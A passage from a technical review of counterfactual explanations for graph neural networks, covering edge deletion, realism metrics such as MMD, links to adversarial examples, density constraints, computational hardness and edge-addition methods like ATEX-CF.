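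Di Mauro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a node that has three neighbours, each of whose messages has weight 1/3. Hard deletion of two edges raises the weight of the remaining message to 1. Setting two of the messages to zero leaves the weight of the third at 1/3. If a layer adds up its weighted messages, the difference between the two results at node $v$ in the first layer is

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u} \left(c'_{uv} - c_{uv}\right)\psi_{uv}$$

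where $u$ runs over the remaining neighbours, $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$, $c_{uv}$ is its original weight and $c'_{uv}$ is its weight after hard deletion. The deleted edges contribute nothing in either case, so the whole difference comes from edges that nobody deleted. In the variant of the worked example where deleting b–c flipped the label, silencing the messages along b–c would have left the prediction unchanged.

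Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations give identical results if zero messages don't affect any layer's output and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions. On a small graph with untrained networks, they tried every possible set of deletions and recorded the largest difference between the two operations' output scores. It was zero for GIN, 0.605 for a graph convolutional network and 0.715 for GATv2, an attention network. It was 0.410 for a network that averages neighbouring nodes' messages, because the zeros still count towards the average.

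The effect of deleting an edge therefore depends on where the zero enters the computation. CF-GNNExplainer sets entries of the adjacency matrix to zero before it computes the degrees, which amounts to hard deletion. Amara and colleagues' soft deletion is much weaker. Their version of GIN adds a transformed edge weight to the neighbour's features, so the features are still passed on when the weight is zero. This probably helps explain why, after fine-tuning, soft deletion generally reduced accuracy by hundredths and hard deletion by tenths.

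Soft deletion preserves the shape of the graph, but it may still give the later layers inputs as unfamiliar as those from a broken graph. In an ordinary graph convolutional network, a node with many neighbours receives many messages with small weights. Silencing most of them leaves a few messages whose weights are still small. Di Mauro and colleagues don't consider either operation correct in general and recommend choosing between them according to the question being asked. Hard deletion is the more natural choice for a counterfactual explanation, because such an explanation proposes a different graph.

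### Accuracy after random deletions

Experiments with random deletions indicate how accurate networks remain when edges are missing in general. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Buffer*, trained two-layer graph convolutional networks for node classification and removed random edges only at test time. They also tested networks trained with DropEdge, which removes a new random set of edges in each round of training. The table gives the networks' average accuracy, in per cent, on Cora, the Wikipedia-based Wiki-CS and Ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network.

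| Dataset | Training | No edges removed | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ordinary | 83.4 | 81.9 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 72.6 |
| Cora | DropEdge | 83.3 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 76.5 | 72.3 |
| Wiki-CS | Ordinary | 80.3 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 69.6 |
| Wiki-CS | DropEdge | 80.2 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.5 | 72.5 |
| Ogbn-arxiv | Ordinary | 71.8 | 70.4 | 68.0 | 62.8 | 44.1 |
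| Ogbn-arxiv | DropEdge | 71.7 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 63.1 | 44.6 |

A paper in Cora has about four citation links on average, so deleting a quarter of the edges removes about one of its direct neighbours. That is comparable to a one-edge counterfactual, and it lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Losing a random neighbour evidently doesn't disrupt these networks much, but the drop in accuracy understates the number of changed predictions because newly correct predictions cancel out new errors.

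*Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning* (2026) reports a larger loss on Citeseer, another citation network. With half the edges removed only at test time, accuracy was 57.0 per cent, compared with 70.8 per cent in Lee and colleagues' tests of the same type of graph neural network. Differences in training and in the choice of test nodes may explain the gap. On the Actor dataset, Lee and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 30.2 to 33.7 per cent when they removed every edge, so the edges there probably did more harm than good.

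Their results also let us roughly separate the effect of lost evidence from that of unfamiliar input. With no edges left, a graph convolutional network has only the node features to work with, just like a simple network trained on the features alone. On Ogbn-arxiv, the simple network reached 56.4 per cent, about 12 points more than the graph network without its edges. Removing the edges lowered the graph network's score by about 28 points in total, so perhaps 12 of those were lost because it hadn't learned to work without edges. On Cora, the graph network without edges did better than the simple one, with 72.6 per cent against 64.9. The penalty for unfamiliar input is evidently large in some datasets and hard to detect in others.

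### Training with dropped edges

Training on graphs with missing edges barely improved the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' two-layer networks on thinned graphs, though it seems an obvious remedy for errors caused by missing edges. The exception was a gain of about three points on Wiki-CS with all edges removed. *DropEdge* (2019) introduced the technique to improve accuracy, especially in deep networks, and reported gains on several datasets.

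They explain this by splitting the training objective in two. If $P$ is the true distribution of labels, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $\tilde{G}$ is the graph $G$ with some edges dropped, DropEdge minimises

$$D_{KL}\big(P \,\|\, Q(y \mid G)\big) + \mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q(y \mid G) - \log Q(y \mid \tilde{G})\big]$$

The first term measures how far the predictions on the complete graph are from the true labels. The second measures how much the model's support for the true labels falls when edges are missing. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, DropEdge lowered the second term on test data but raised the first, so the total hardly changed. They attribute this to the aggregation step, which mixes node representations differently when the edges differ, even if the representations were identical before the layer.

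One solution adds a small block to each layer that adjusts the layer's output according to the node's degree. Only this block is trained, using graphs with dropped edges, while the rest of the network stays frozen. After this training, removing every edge lowered accuracy on Cora only from 84.8 to 84.2 per cent. So a network can learn to handle missing edges, but counterfactuals for the modified network don't necessarily explain the original one.

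Stable predictions can still be wrong. DropEdge randomly deletes edges during training but keeps the original labels. That makes sense for a citation network, where a paper keeps its topic when a citation is removed. In Tree-Cycles, it would teach the model to classify nodes on a broken ring as ring nodes, so the edited graph would be familiar but mislabeled.

Random edge dropping may also train a network on the wrong kind of graph. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for knowledge graphs (networks of facts about people, places and other entities), addresses this problem for models that evaluate explanations. Dropping edges uniformly at random thins the whole graph, whereas an explanation usually concentrates on a few entities and relations. A counterfactual search also concentrates its deletions, so a network trained with random dropping could still have to extrapolate on the graphs that the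 search finds.

### The case for staying within the data

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation*, argued that explanations should avoid unfamiliar graphs altogether. They gave an example using occlusion, a method that removes parts of the input one at a time and ranks them by how much the output changes. The model in the example detects cliques, groups of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. Occlusion gave the highest rank to an edge outside any clique. Deleting that edge disconnected the graph, and the model had been trained only on connected graphs. Faber and colleagues think this mismatch probably distorted the model's output.

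"Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation" argues that an explanation method should use only graphs consistent with the distribution of the training data, a requirement it calls "distribution compliant explanation". It contrasts this with adversarial attacks, which look for small changes that exploit a model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A compliant method should disregard such behaviour and look for patterns the model uses on ordinary graphs. This suits someone who wants the usual reason for a prediction, but someone checking the model for weaknesses would also want to know about the odd behaviour.

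CoGE compares the unedited graph with the ten most similar graphs that have the same label and the ten most similar that have a different one. The distance between two graphs is the least total work needed to move weight from the node representations of one to those of the other. CoGE then adjusts the node weights of the graph it is explaining to bring it closer to the graphs with a different label and further from those with the same label. The nodes that lose the most weight are those that distinguish the graph's class.

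Faber and colleagues tested CoGE on CYCLIQ, a dataset of random trees with either cycles or cliques attached. On graphs with cliques, 99 per cent of the edges that CoGE ranked highest belonged to a clique, compared with 86 per cent for occlusion and 58 per cent for random choice. On graphs with cycles, the figures were 78, 39 and 41 per cent. Occlusion was clearly better than chance for cliques, so unfamiliar graphs didn't always make it fail. It was no better than chance for cycles, perhaps because breaking a cycle can leave a graph with neither a cycle nor a clique, for which the model had learned no label. The comparison can't show how much of CoGE's advantage comes from avoiding unfamiliar graphs, because CoGE also uses information from other graphs that occlusion ignores.

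The requirement is also hard to combine with minimality. In a CYCLIQ graph with a single cycle, deleting an edge of the cycle leaves a plain tree, and deleting any other edge disconnects the graph. Neither result resembles the training data, so no single deletion meets the requirement. To meet it, a counterfactual would have to replace the cycle with a clique, which means adding five edges if the cycle has five nodes.

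## Whether a small change is a realistic change

CF-GNNExplainer's loss penalises the number of deleted edges but has no term for realism. The penalty might still favour realistic graphs indirectly, because the original graph is real and a graph that differs from it by one or two edges should be nearly as realistic.

### Why distance might be enough

Let $p(x)$ measure how common inputs like $x$ are in the data, and suppose that $\log p$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. Then every counterfactual $x'$ satisfies

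$$\log p(x') \geq \log p(x) - L\, d(x, x')$$

so a shorter distance raises the lower limit on how common $x'$ can be. Chen and colleagues reason in a similar way when they credit small perturbations with reducing the effect of distribution shift on predictions. Simple graph statistics support them, since deleting one edge from a 30-node graph changes the degrees of only two nodes.

Closeness also matters for reasons other than realism. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes two altered versions of a rejected loan application, both of which the model would accept. The first is as close as possible to the original, and the second differs from the first only in that it also changes the applicant's gender. If the model ignores gender, showing the applicant the second version wrongly suggests that gender was a reason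 for the refusal. An unnecessary edit to a graph misleads in the same way.

People may also learn more from close counterfactuals. In the user study *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), participants had to work out how to feed aliens in an abstract game. Those who saw the closest counterfactuals learned better than those who saw counterfactuals constrained to be plausible, perhaps because the plausible ones differed more from what the participants had entered. The result may not carry over to chemists, because they already have expectations about molecules, while the participants started with none about what aliens eat.

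### One edit can be a large change

The inequality above can fail on graphs because the smallest change is one edge, and one edge can be enough to break a rule. A search over incomes can shrink a change from £1,000 to £10, but a search over molecules can't remove part of a bond. If the altered graph is impossible, $p(x')$ is zero and no finite $L$ satisfies the inequality.

An edit count weights every edge equally, so once a search is down to a single edit, a heavier penalty can't direct it towards a more realistic edit. The penalty can only stop the search from finding any edit that flips the prediction.

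The penalty also measures distance from the input, not from the data as a whole. If the input is an unusual molecule, the smallest change that flips the prediction may move it even further from the other molecules, and the penalty is the same as for a change of the same size that moves it closer to them.

*Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) gives a tabular example of the same problem. A model values a Manhattan condo with one bedroom, one bathroom and 679 square feet at less than $1 million. DiCE, a popular search method that balances closeness against variety, flips the prediction by changing only the floor area, to 1,750 square feet. This breaks one of the paper's rules, that a condo with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another cannot be smaller, because the data include a condo with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,400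 square feet. A counterfactual that obeys the rule has three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. It changes two features instead of one and is about twice as far from the original on the paper's scale.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To test whether altered graphs resemble real ones, researchers often use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two sets. O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, describe the usual procedure. It first turns every graph into a list of numbers, typically in one of these ways:

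- The degree histogram records what share of the nodes have one neighbour, two neighbours and so on.
- The clustering histogram records, for each node, what share of the possible edges between its neighbours exist. A node whose neighbours all share edges scores 1, and a node that belongs to no triangle scores 0.
- The spectrum histogram records the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, where $D$ contains the node degrees without self-loops. The eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2 and depend on the shape of the whole graph. For example, an extra eigenvalue of zero appears when a graph splits into two pieces that each have edges.

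A kernel $k$ then scores the similarity of any two lists. For $n$ altered graphs $x_i$ and $m$ real graphs $y_j$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. The result is zero when the sets are identical. With a kernel that ranges from 0 to 1, it can't exceed 2.

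Removing one edge from a five-node ring, for example, turns it into a path. Every node in the ring has two neighbours, whereas in the path 40 per cent of the nodes have one neighbour and 60 per cent have two. With the Gaussian kernel $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2)$, the similarity of the two degree histograms is $\exp(-0.16) = 0.852$. If each set contains only one of these graphs, $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.852 = 0.296$. Another common kernel replaces the straight-line distance with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other. This requires moving 0.4 of the weight by one step, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ drops to 0.154 for the same two graphs.

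The clustering histogram doesn't change in this example because neither graph contains a triangle. O'Bray and colleagues point out that deleting edges from a triangle-free graph never changes its clustering. Clustering is therefore nearly useless for assessing edge deletions in Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, and in molecules, where rings of three atoms are rare.

### Edit shares beside MMD

Chen and colleagues report both edit shares and MMD values for six methods. Their own method, ICExplainer, generates counterfactuals from a learned model of the data. D4Explainer and ProxyExplainer also train models to stay close to the data, while PGExplainer trains one network to score the edges of every graph. Chen and colleagues turned factual explanations into counterfactuals by deleting the edges that the factual method ranked most important. The MMD sum in the table adds the values for degree, clustering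 and spectrum.

| Method | MUTAG: flip rate | MUTAG: edges changed | MUTAG: MMD sum | Tree-Grid: flip rate | Tree-Grid: edges changed | Tree-Grid: MMD sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 17% | 21% | 0.301 | 48% | 40% | 0.288 |
| PGExplainer | 32% | 21% | 1.078 | 47% | 40% | 0.454 |
| CF² | 76% | 46% | 0.277 | 70% | 13% | 0.260 |
| D4Explainer | 68% | 10% | 0.231 | 88% | 27% | 0.218 |
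| ProxyExplainer | 37% | 9% | 0.168 | 80% | 20% | 0.349 |
| ICExplainer | 84% | 5% | 0.163 | 94% | 8% | 0.161 |

Two methods can change the same share of edges and get very different sums. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer each change about 21 per cent, but their sums are 0.301 and 1.078. On Tree-Grid, CF² changes 13 per cent of the edges and D4Explainer 27 per cent, yet CF² has the higher sum and so is less realistic by this measure. Their degree terms are almost equal, at 0.183 and 0.182, and most of the difference between their sums comes from the spectrum term. D4Explainer can add edges as well as delete them, which probably explains how it makes twice as many changes without disturbing the degrees more than CF² does.

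Still, ranking the six methods by edit share gives a fairly similar order to ranking them by MMD sum. The rank correlation is 0.83 on MUTAG, 0.71 on Tree-Grid, 0.66 on Tree-Cycles and 0.94 on BA-2Motifs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but a distance penalty seems to secure some realism, though not reliably.

ICExplainer has the smallest MMD sum on all four datasets and changes the smallest share of edges on all but BA-2Motifs, where it changes 10.7 per cent and ProxyExplainer changes 9.6 per cent. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of learning the data distribution from the benefit of making fewer edits.

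PGExplainer's sum on MUTAG is the most striking number in the table and the least trustworthy. The spectrum accounts for 1.074 of it, while the degree term is only 0.0025, the lowest of the six, compared with 0.279 for GNNExplainer. But deleting 21 per cent of the edges lowers the average degree by 21 per cent whichever edges are deleted, so two methods that delete the same share should both change the degree distribution. PGExplainer's edit share had a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points over five runs, so its MMD values may come from an untypical run.

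*D4Explainer* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, has a similar table for three molecular datasets, in which PGExplainer's sum on "Mutag" is an unremarkable 0.190. CF-GNNExplainer does rather well, although it has only its distance penalty to keep it near the data. Its sums are 0.155, 0.126 and 0.163, compared with 0.142, 0.086 and 0.136 for D4Explainer, and it ranks second or third of ten methods on each dataset. But this table also contains oddities, such as the random baseline's clustering term of 1.977 on one dataset. That is almost the maximum for a squared MMD, and it's hard to see how deleting bonds from molecules with few triangles could produce it.

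### How much MMD can establish

MMD has no natural scale. O'Bray and colleagues recommend also reporting the MMD between the training and test graphs, to show how far apart two sets of real graphs are. Neither table includes it, so readers can't tell whether ICExplainer's 0.163 on MUTAG is close to real data, or whether its lead of 0.005 over ProxyExplainer matters. Adding three terms makes this worse, since a difference of 0.1 in degree may not be as serious as one of 0.1 in spectrum.

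The choice of kernel can also change the ranking. O'Bray and colleagues compared three graph-generating models and found that, on one dataset, any of them could come first depending on the MMD settings. When they progressively damaged a set of graphs, MMD often stayed nearly constant until the damage was extreme, and with some settings it fell. They suggest using this kind of test to choose the kernel, so that MMD at least rises as graphs get worse.

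Even a well-chosen MMD describes sets. *Beyond MMD* (2025) makes the point that it was never meant for judging individual graphs, but a counterfactual explanation is an individual graph. A few impossible graphs barely affect the result. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the altered graphs come from some strange distribution $Q$ and the rest are distributed exactly like the real data $P$. Then

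$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,\; P\big) = \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{MMD}^2(Q, P)$$

If one graph in twenty is impossible, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0025, so the squared MMD is at most 0.005. The three histograms also ignore the types of atoms and bonds. A molecule in which a hydrogen atom has four neighbours and a carbon atom has one could have the same degree histogram as a molecule with a methyl group.

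Different flip rates on MUTAG further complicate the comparison, as GNNExplainer flipped 17 per cent of the predictions and ICExplainer flipped 84 per cent. If the MMD values cover all altered graphs, most of GNNExplainer's graphs are not counterfactuals. If they cover only the graphs whose predictions flipped, the two methods' values come from largely different molecules.

### The same search finds adversarial examples

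An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Freiesleben notes that researchers can find both adversarial examples and counterfactuals by minimising the sum of prediction error and distance that Wachter and colleagues use. Wachter's group had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but say they differ in meaning. A changed income makes sense to a person in a way that a changed pixel doesn't.

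Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare specific methods. For a model with a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and its decision boundary at zero, the attack DeepFool takes the shortest step to the boundary:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

The method of Wachter and colleagues produces the same step if its target is the boundary and the weight on distance shrinks to zero. A method for explaining models and a method for attacking them can therefore produce the same altered input.

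One way to separate the two is by intent, since an attacker wants to hide the change and an explainer wants to show it. Freiesleben doesn't accept this as a definition. A loan applicant could use a counterfactual to trick the lender, and an engineer could use an adversarial example to understand the model. He proposes accuracy instead: an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but nobody could find an adversarial example for it. (He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible and an adversarial example only close enough.)

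This definition separates three kinds of edit to BA-2Motifs graphs. Turning a ring into a house changes the true label, so a model that switches to "house" is right. An edit in the random base doesn't change the true label, so if the original prediction was correct, a flipped prediction is a misclassification. In the brute-force search by Villia and colleagues, 40 per cent of the single edits that flipped a prediction were of this kind. A broken ring belongs to neither class. Freiesleben reserves the term "adversarial" for inputs that have a true label, so a broken ring can't be an adversarial example.

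Freiesleben also explains why a search for the nearest flip tends to find errors in image classifiers. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest input with a different predicted label is more likely to be one the model has never learned about than a real member of another class. The graphs in BA-2Motifs are also a tiny share of the possible ones, but its classes lie close together, because a house and a ring differ by a single edge. Even so, at most five of the 300 possible single-edge edits to a 25-node graph turn one motif into the other, so the search has many more chances to find an error than a real change of motif.

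Researchers disagree about where adversarial examples come from. If they arise only because inputs are unfamiliar, keeping the search near the data should remove most adversarial flips. One theory that Freiesleben reviews instead attributes them to patterns that people don't notice but that really do predict the label in the training data. Realistic graphs contain such patterns too, and a realistic input can still be misclassified. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare a counterfactual method and an attack that both search among the outputs of a generative model, and they prove that the two have the same objective if they use the same model and every feature is free to change.

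### Bringing the data into the search

Several methods for tabular data measure realism during the search itself. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) sets out a version with a minimum density:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',\ \ \hat{p}_{y'}(x') \geq \delta$$

Here $\hat{p}_{y'}$ estimates how densely the examples with the new label $y'$ are packed around $x'$. The method still chooses the closest candidate, but only from those in sufficiently dense regions.

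*Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) makes a density constraint practical for linear models and decision trees. It estimates the density with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters. The region where the sum exceeds $\delta$ can have dents or holes, so the method instead requires a single cluster to exceed $\delta$, which guarantees that the sum does too. A single cluster exceeds $\delta$ inside an ellipsoid, which is convex (it has no dents or holes), so a standard solver can find the closest point efficiently. The resulting counterfactuals consistently lay in dense regions, as the constraint requires, but how realistic they are depends on how well the mixture fits the data. Graphs have no comparable shortcut, because an edge is either present or absent and a solver can't move gradually between the two.

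A method can also penalize counterfactuals that fall in sparse regions of the data. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) tested several density estimates and found that such a penalty generally raised the flip rate compared with using no density term, so realism and flipping the prediction evidently don't always compete. A learned measure aimed at the desired class worked better than general outlier scores.

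Another option is to require counterfactuals to stay close to the training examples. The original graph is a real example, so a counterfactual two edits away from it is already within two edits of a real graph. Closeness to the nearest example therefore adds a constraint only if it excludes the original, uses a different distance or counts only examples with the new label. The extreme version returns an existing example, which is certain to be realistic. Asael and colleagues tested this as a way to repair unrealistic counterfactuals. When some features had to stay fixed, it failed in 10 to 20 per cent of cases, and on three of their four datasets the examples it did find were 63 to 197 per cent further away than their own method's repairs.

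Another option is to use rules about which combinations of features are plausible. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a method that learns such rules from the data or takes them from an expert. One example in the paper is that a man has zero probability of being pregnant. DANCE adds a penalty for breaking these rules to its penalties for distance and the number of changes, so the search can still accept a violation if the rest of the objective improves enough.

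Asael and colleagues require every counterfactual to obey all the rules. Their method alternates between DiCE, which finds inputs that flip the prediction, and a solver, which moves each one to the nearest input that obeys the rules. If the move undoes the flip, the search continues from there. For example, the solver shrinks the 1,750-square-foot condo above to 704 square feet, which puts it back below $1 million.

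Between 55.9 and 100 per cent of DiCE's own counterfactuals broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset. Removing all violations increased the distance from the original input by less than 10 per cent on two datasets and by up to 31 per cent on a third. On the housing data the distance fell by 36 to 45 per cent, because DiCE had changed the inputs more than necessary. So making a counterfactual realistic can require little extra change, at least in tabular data, though each dataset's results come from only ten inputs.

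Asael and colleagues also tested four methods that already model the data, two of them built on generative models. More surprisingly, every valid counterfactual these methods produced on Adult, a dataset about income, broke at least one rule. However, the methods were not given the rules, and some rules may be too strict. For example, the limit of 704 square feet comes from a single small three-bedroom condo in the data, but it rules out every larger condo with one bedroom and one bathroom, even though such condos are clearly possible. Valence rules from chemistry have a better foundation than patterns that an algorithm finds in a few thousand rows.

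### The computational price of realism

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study searches for counterfactuals that a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, must accept. They assume that features are binary, as edges are, and ask whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the prediction.

Without a detector, the question is easy for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. The search ranks the features by how far changing each one would move the total towards the threshold, and changes the highest-ranked first. This method can fail when there is a detector, even if the detector is another perceptron. Suppose that each change adds the same amount to both models' totals, that the classifier flips when the additions reach 100, and that the detector rejects anything above 100. The changes must then add up to exactly 100.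 Finding such a set of changes is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

Explaining a decision diagram, which is a generalisation of a decision tree, also goes from polynomial to NP-complete when the detector is a neural network, but it stays polynomial when the detector is another decision diagram. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, finding a realistic explanation is at least as hard as explaining the detector. A simple model therefore loses much of its advantage if recognising realistic inputs requires a complicated detector.

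For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete with or without a detector. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey such results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Citing Verma and colleagues, they list the problem as NP-complete for ordinary counterfactuals of graph neural networks, but they list no result for realistic ones. A detector that accepts every graph leaves the ordinary problem unchanged, so a method that works with any detector must also solve the ordinary problem. If the detector is quick to run, checking a proposed counterfactual is still quick, so the problem stays in NP.

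Accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues study models with binary inputs, using Wachter and colleagues' objective, which adds the prediction error to a penalty for the changes. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer. The factor applies to the total, not to the number of edits. Since the number of edits can't exceed the number of features, the difficulty probably lies in finding any input that gives the desired output.

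Artelt and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and suggest looking for reasonably good counterfactuals instead of optimal ones. For small graphs, whether a computer can check every combination of edits depends on how many edits a realistic counterfactual needs. It can run every possible pair of edits to a 25-node graph through a model and a detector. But if the nearest realistic counterfactual is five edits away, as when a five-node cycle has to become a clique, it would have to search about 19.6 billion combinations of five edits.

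## Adding and rewiring edges

Some predictions change only if the graph gains an edge. *ATEX-CF* gives an example from Loan-Decision, a synthetic social network in which applicants get a loan if their income is above 5 and they have more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Adding an edge would be enough to get her approved, while deleting one would take her further from approval. But counting edits doesn't distinguish a plausible new connection, such as a colleague, from an implausible one, such as a billionaire she will never meet.

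The rule determines the true labels, but a trained network may only approximate it. CF-GNNExplainer, which can't add edges, still flipped 45 per cent of the predictions on this dataset. Many of these flips were probably from approval to rejection, since losing a connection can disqualify an applicant.

An added edge can also represent a real relationship that nobody has recorded. Villia and colleagues describe a network of known drug interactions in which a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. Adding an edge between A and drug C changes the prediction to a hypersensitivity reaction. Such networks are incomplete because testing every combination would be expensive and dangerous, so the counterfactual may be worth investigating for a patient who already takes C.

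### A much larger search

A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges allows 25 single deletions and 275 single additions. For three edits, there are 2,300 possible sets if only deletions are allowed and 4,455,100 if additions are also allowed. The gap grows with the graph because the number of node pairs rises with the square of the number of nodes. Cora has 5,278 edges and about 3.66 million unconnected pairs of nodes.

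More candidates also mean more accidental flips. Suppose again that 3 per cent of edits flip a prediction only because the graph becomes unfamiliar. The probability of finding at least one such flip was about 53 per cent with 25 independent candidates, and it rises above 99.9 per cent with 300. Allowing additions therefore makes it possible for the search to find the realistic counterfactual, but also adds many accidental flips that it could return instead.

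Most methods restrict the additions. C2Explainer considers only edges from a larger graph that the user defines in advance. MEG and LEGIT use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, but they need detailed domain knowledge. InduCE, by Verma and colleagues, also learns a policy for choosing edits and can both add and delete edges.

### What rewiring preserves

Rewiring can keep every node's degree the same. If a search deletes the edges a–b and c–d and adds a–c and b–d, each of the four nodes loses one neighbour and gains another. In a graph convolutional network, messages along the unchanged edges keep their weights, because those weights depend only on degrees. The degree histogram doesn't change either, so the edit doesn't affect an MMD based on it.

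Rewiring that keeps each node's number of neighbours can still change other properties. For example, suppose a ring has eight nodes, numbered in order, and edges 4–5 and 8–1 are replaced with 4–1 and 5–8. Every node still has two neighbours and there are still no triangles, but the ring has become two separate squares. In a molecule, the new edges may also join atoms that don't bond with each other, or replace a double bond with a single one, leaving an atom with the wrong valence.

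A swap of this kind takes four edits, so a search for the fewest edits will select any smaller change that flips the prediction instead, even if that change alters the node degrees.

### Penalties for degree and clustering

ATEX-CF explains node classification and starts from a limited set of candidate edits. It can delete any edge in the target's neighbourhood, up to one step beyond the network's reach. The candidate additions come from GOttack, an adversarial attack that learns which structural positions, such as the centre of a star, make a node effective to connect to the target. On Cora, ATEX-CF flipped 69 per cent of predictions with GOttack's candidates and 46 per cent with random ones.

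The search then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{dist} + \lambda_3\left(\alpha_{deg}\,\mathrm{DegAnom} + \alpha_{motif}\,\mathrm{MotifViol}\right)$$

The prediction term has the same form as in CF-GNNExplainer, and $\mathcal{L}_{dist}$ is the number of edits. The two new terms are

$$\mathrm{DegAnom} = \sum_i \frac{|d'_i - d_i|}{1 + d_i}, \qquad \mathrm{MotifViol} = \sum_i |c'_i - c_i|$$

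where $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the degrees of node $i$ before and after the edits, not counting self-loops, and $c_i$ and $c'_i$ are its clustering coefficients. Each candidate has a value between −1 and 1. A value above 0.5 adds the edge, and a value below −0.5 deletes it. The search keeps only the strongest edits, normally up to five, and finally tries to drop them one by one without losing the flip.

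Deleting an edge between nodes of degree 2 and 4 adds $1/3 + 1/5 = 0.533$ to DegAnom. Adding an edge between two such nodes adds the same amount, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the degrees rise or fall. With the default weights ($\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0.5$, $\alpha_{deg} = 1.5$, $\alpha_{motif} = 1$), the penalty for either edit is 0.5 for its size plus 0.4 for the degree changes, provided that it leaves clustering unchanged.

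Changes at well-connected nodes add little to DegAnom. Linking Alice to someone else with three connections adds $1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5$, but linking her to a billionaire with 99 connections adds only 0.26. Neither penalty depends on income, so the objective favours the link to the billionaire unless the clustering term outweighs the difference.

Both penalties compare the edited graph with the original, not the training data, so they are weighted distance penalties. BA-2Motifs, although it is a graph-classification dataset, shows how this can go wrong. Adding one edge across a five-node ring turns it into a house. If the three nodes of the new triangle have no links to the random base, this adds 0.667 to DegAnom and 1.667 to MotifViol, for a weighted total of 2.67. Deleting an edge of the original ring between two nodes that have no links to the base also adds 0.667 to DegAnom but nothing to MotifViol,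 for a weighted total of 1. The broken ring, which belongs to neither class, therefore gets a lower penalty than the house, which is an ordinary member of the other class.

*ATEX-CF* acknowledges that the penalties may only partly prevent out-of-distribution explanations. The penalties don't account for time, for instance, so they can't stop an explanation from adding a citation from an old paper to a newer one.

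### A plausibility score built from the penalty

The method's plausibility score is the same penalty on a different scale. If $L$ is the weighted sum of the degree and clustering terms, the published formula simplifies to

$$S = \frac{2}{1 + e^{L}}$$

A graph with no penalty scores 1. With the default weights, the deletion between nodes of degree 2 and 4 scores 0.62, the broken ring 0.54 and the house 0.13.

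ATEX-CF averaged 0.75 on Cora and CF-GNNExplainer 0.64, but only ATEX-CF had minimised the quantity used to calculate the score. Minimising it directly helped only a little, since ATEX-CF still scored 0.71 without that penalty in its objective. Its score seems to come more from making few edits and from the choice of candidates.

The score also depends heavily on the dataset. GOttack, which always made five edits, scored 0.10 on Cora but 0.62 on Ogbn-arxiv. Nodes in Ogbn-arxiv average about 14 neighbours, compared with four in Cora, so five edits change their degrees proportionally less.

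### Making additions expensive

To test what additions contribute, *ATEX-CF* gave them a higher cost than deletions. If an addition costs $C$ and a deletion costs 1, the edits must satisfy

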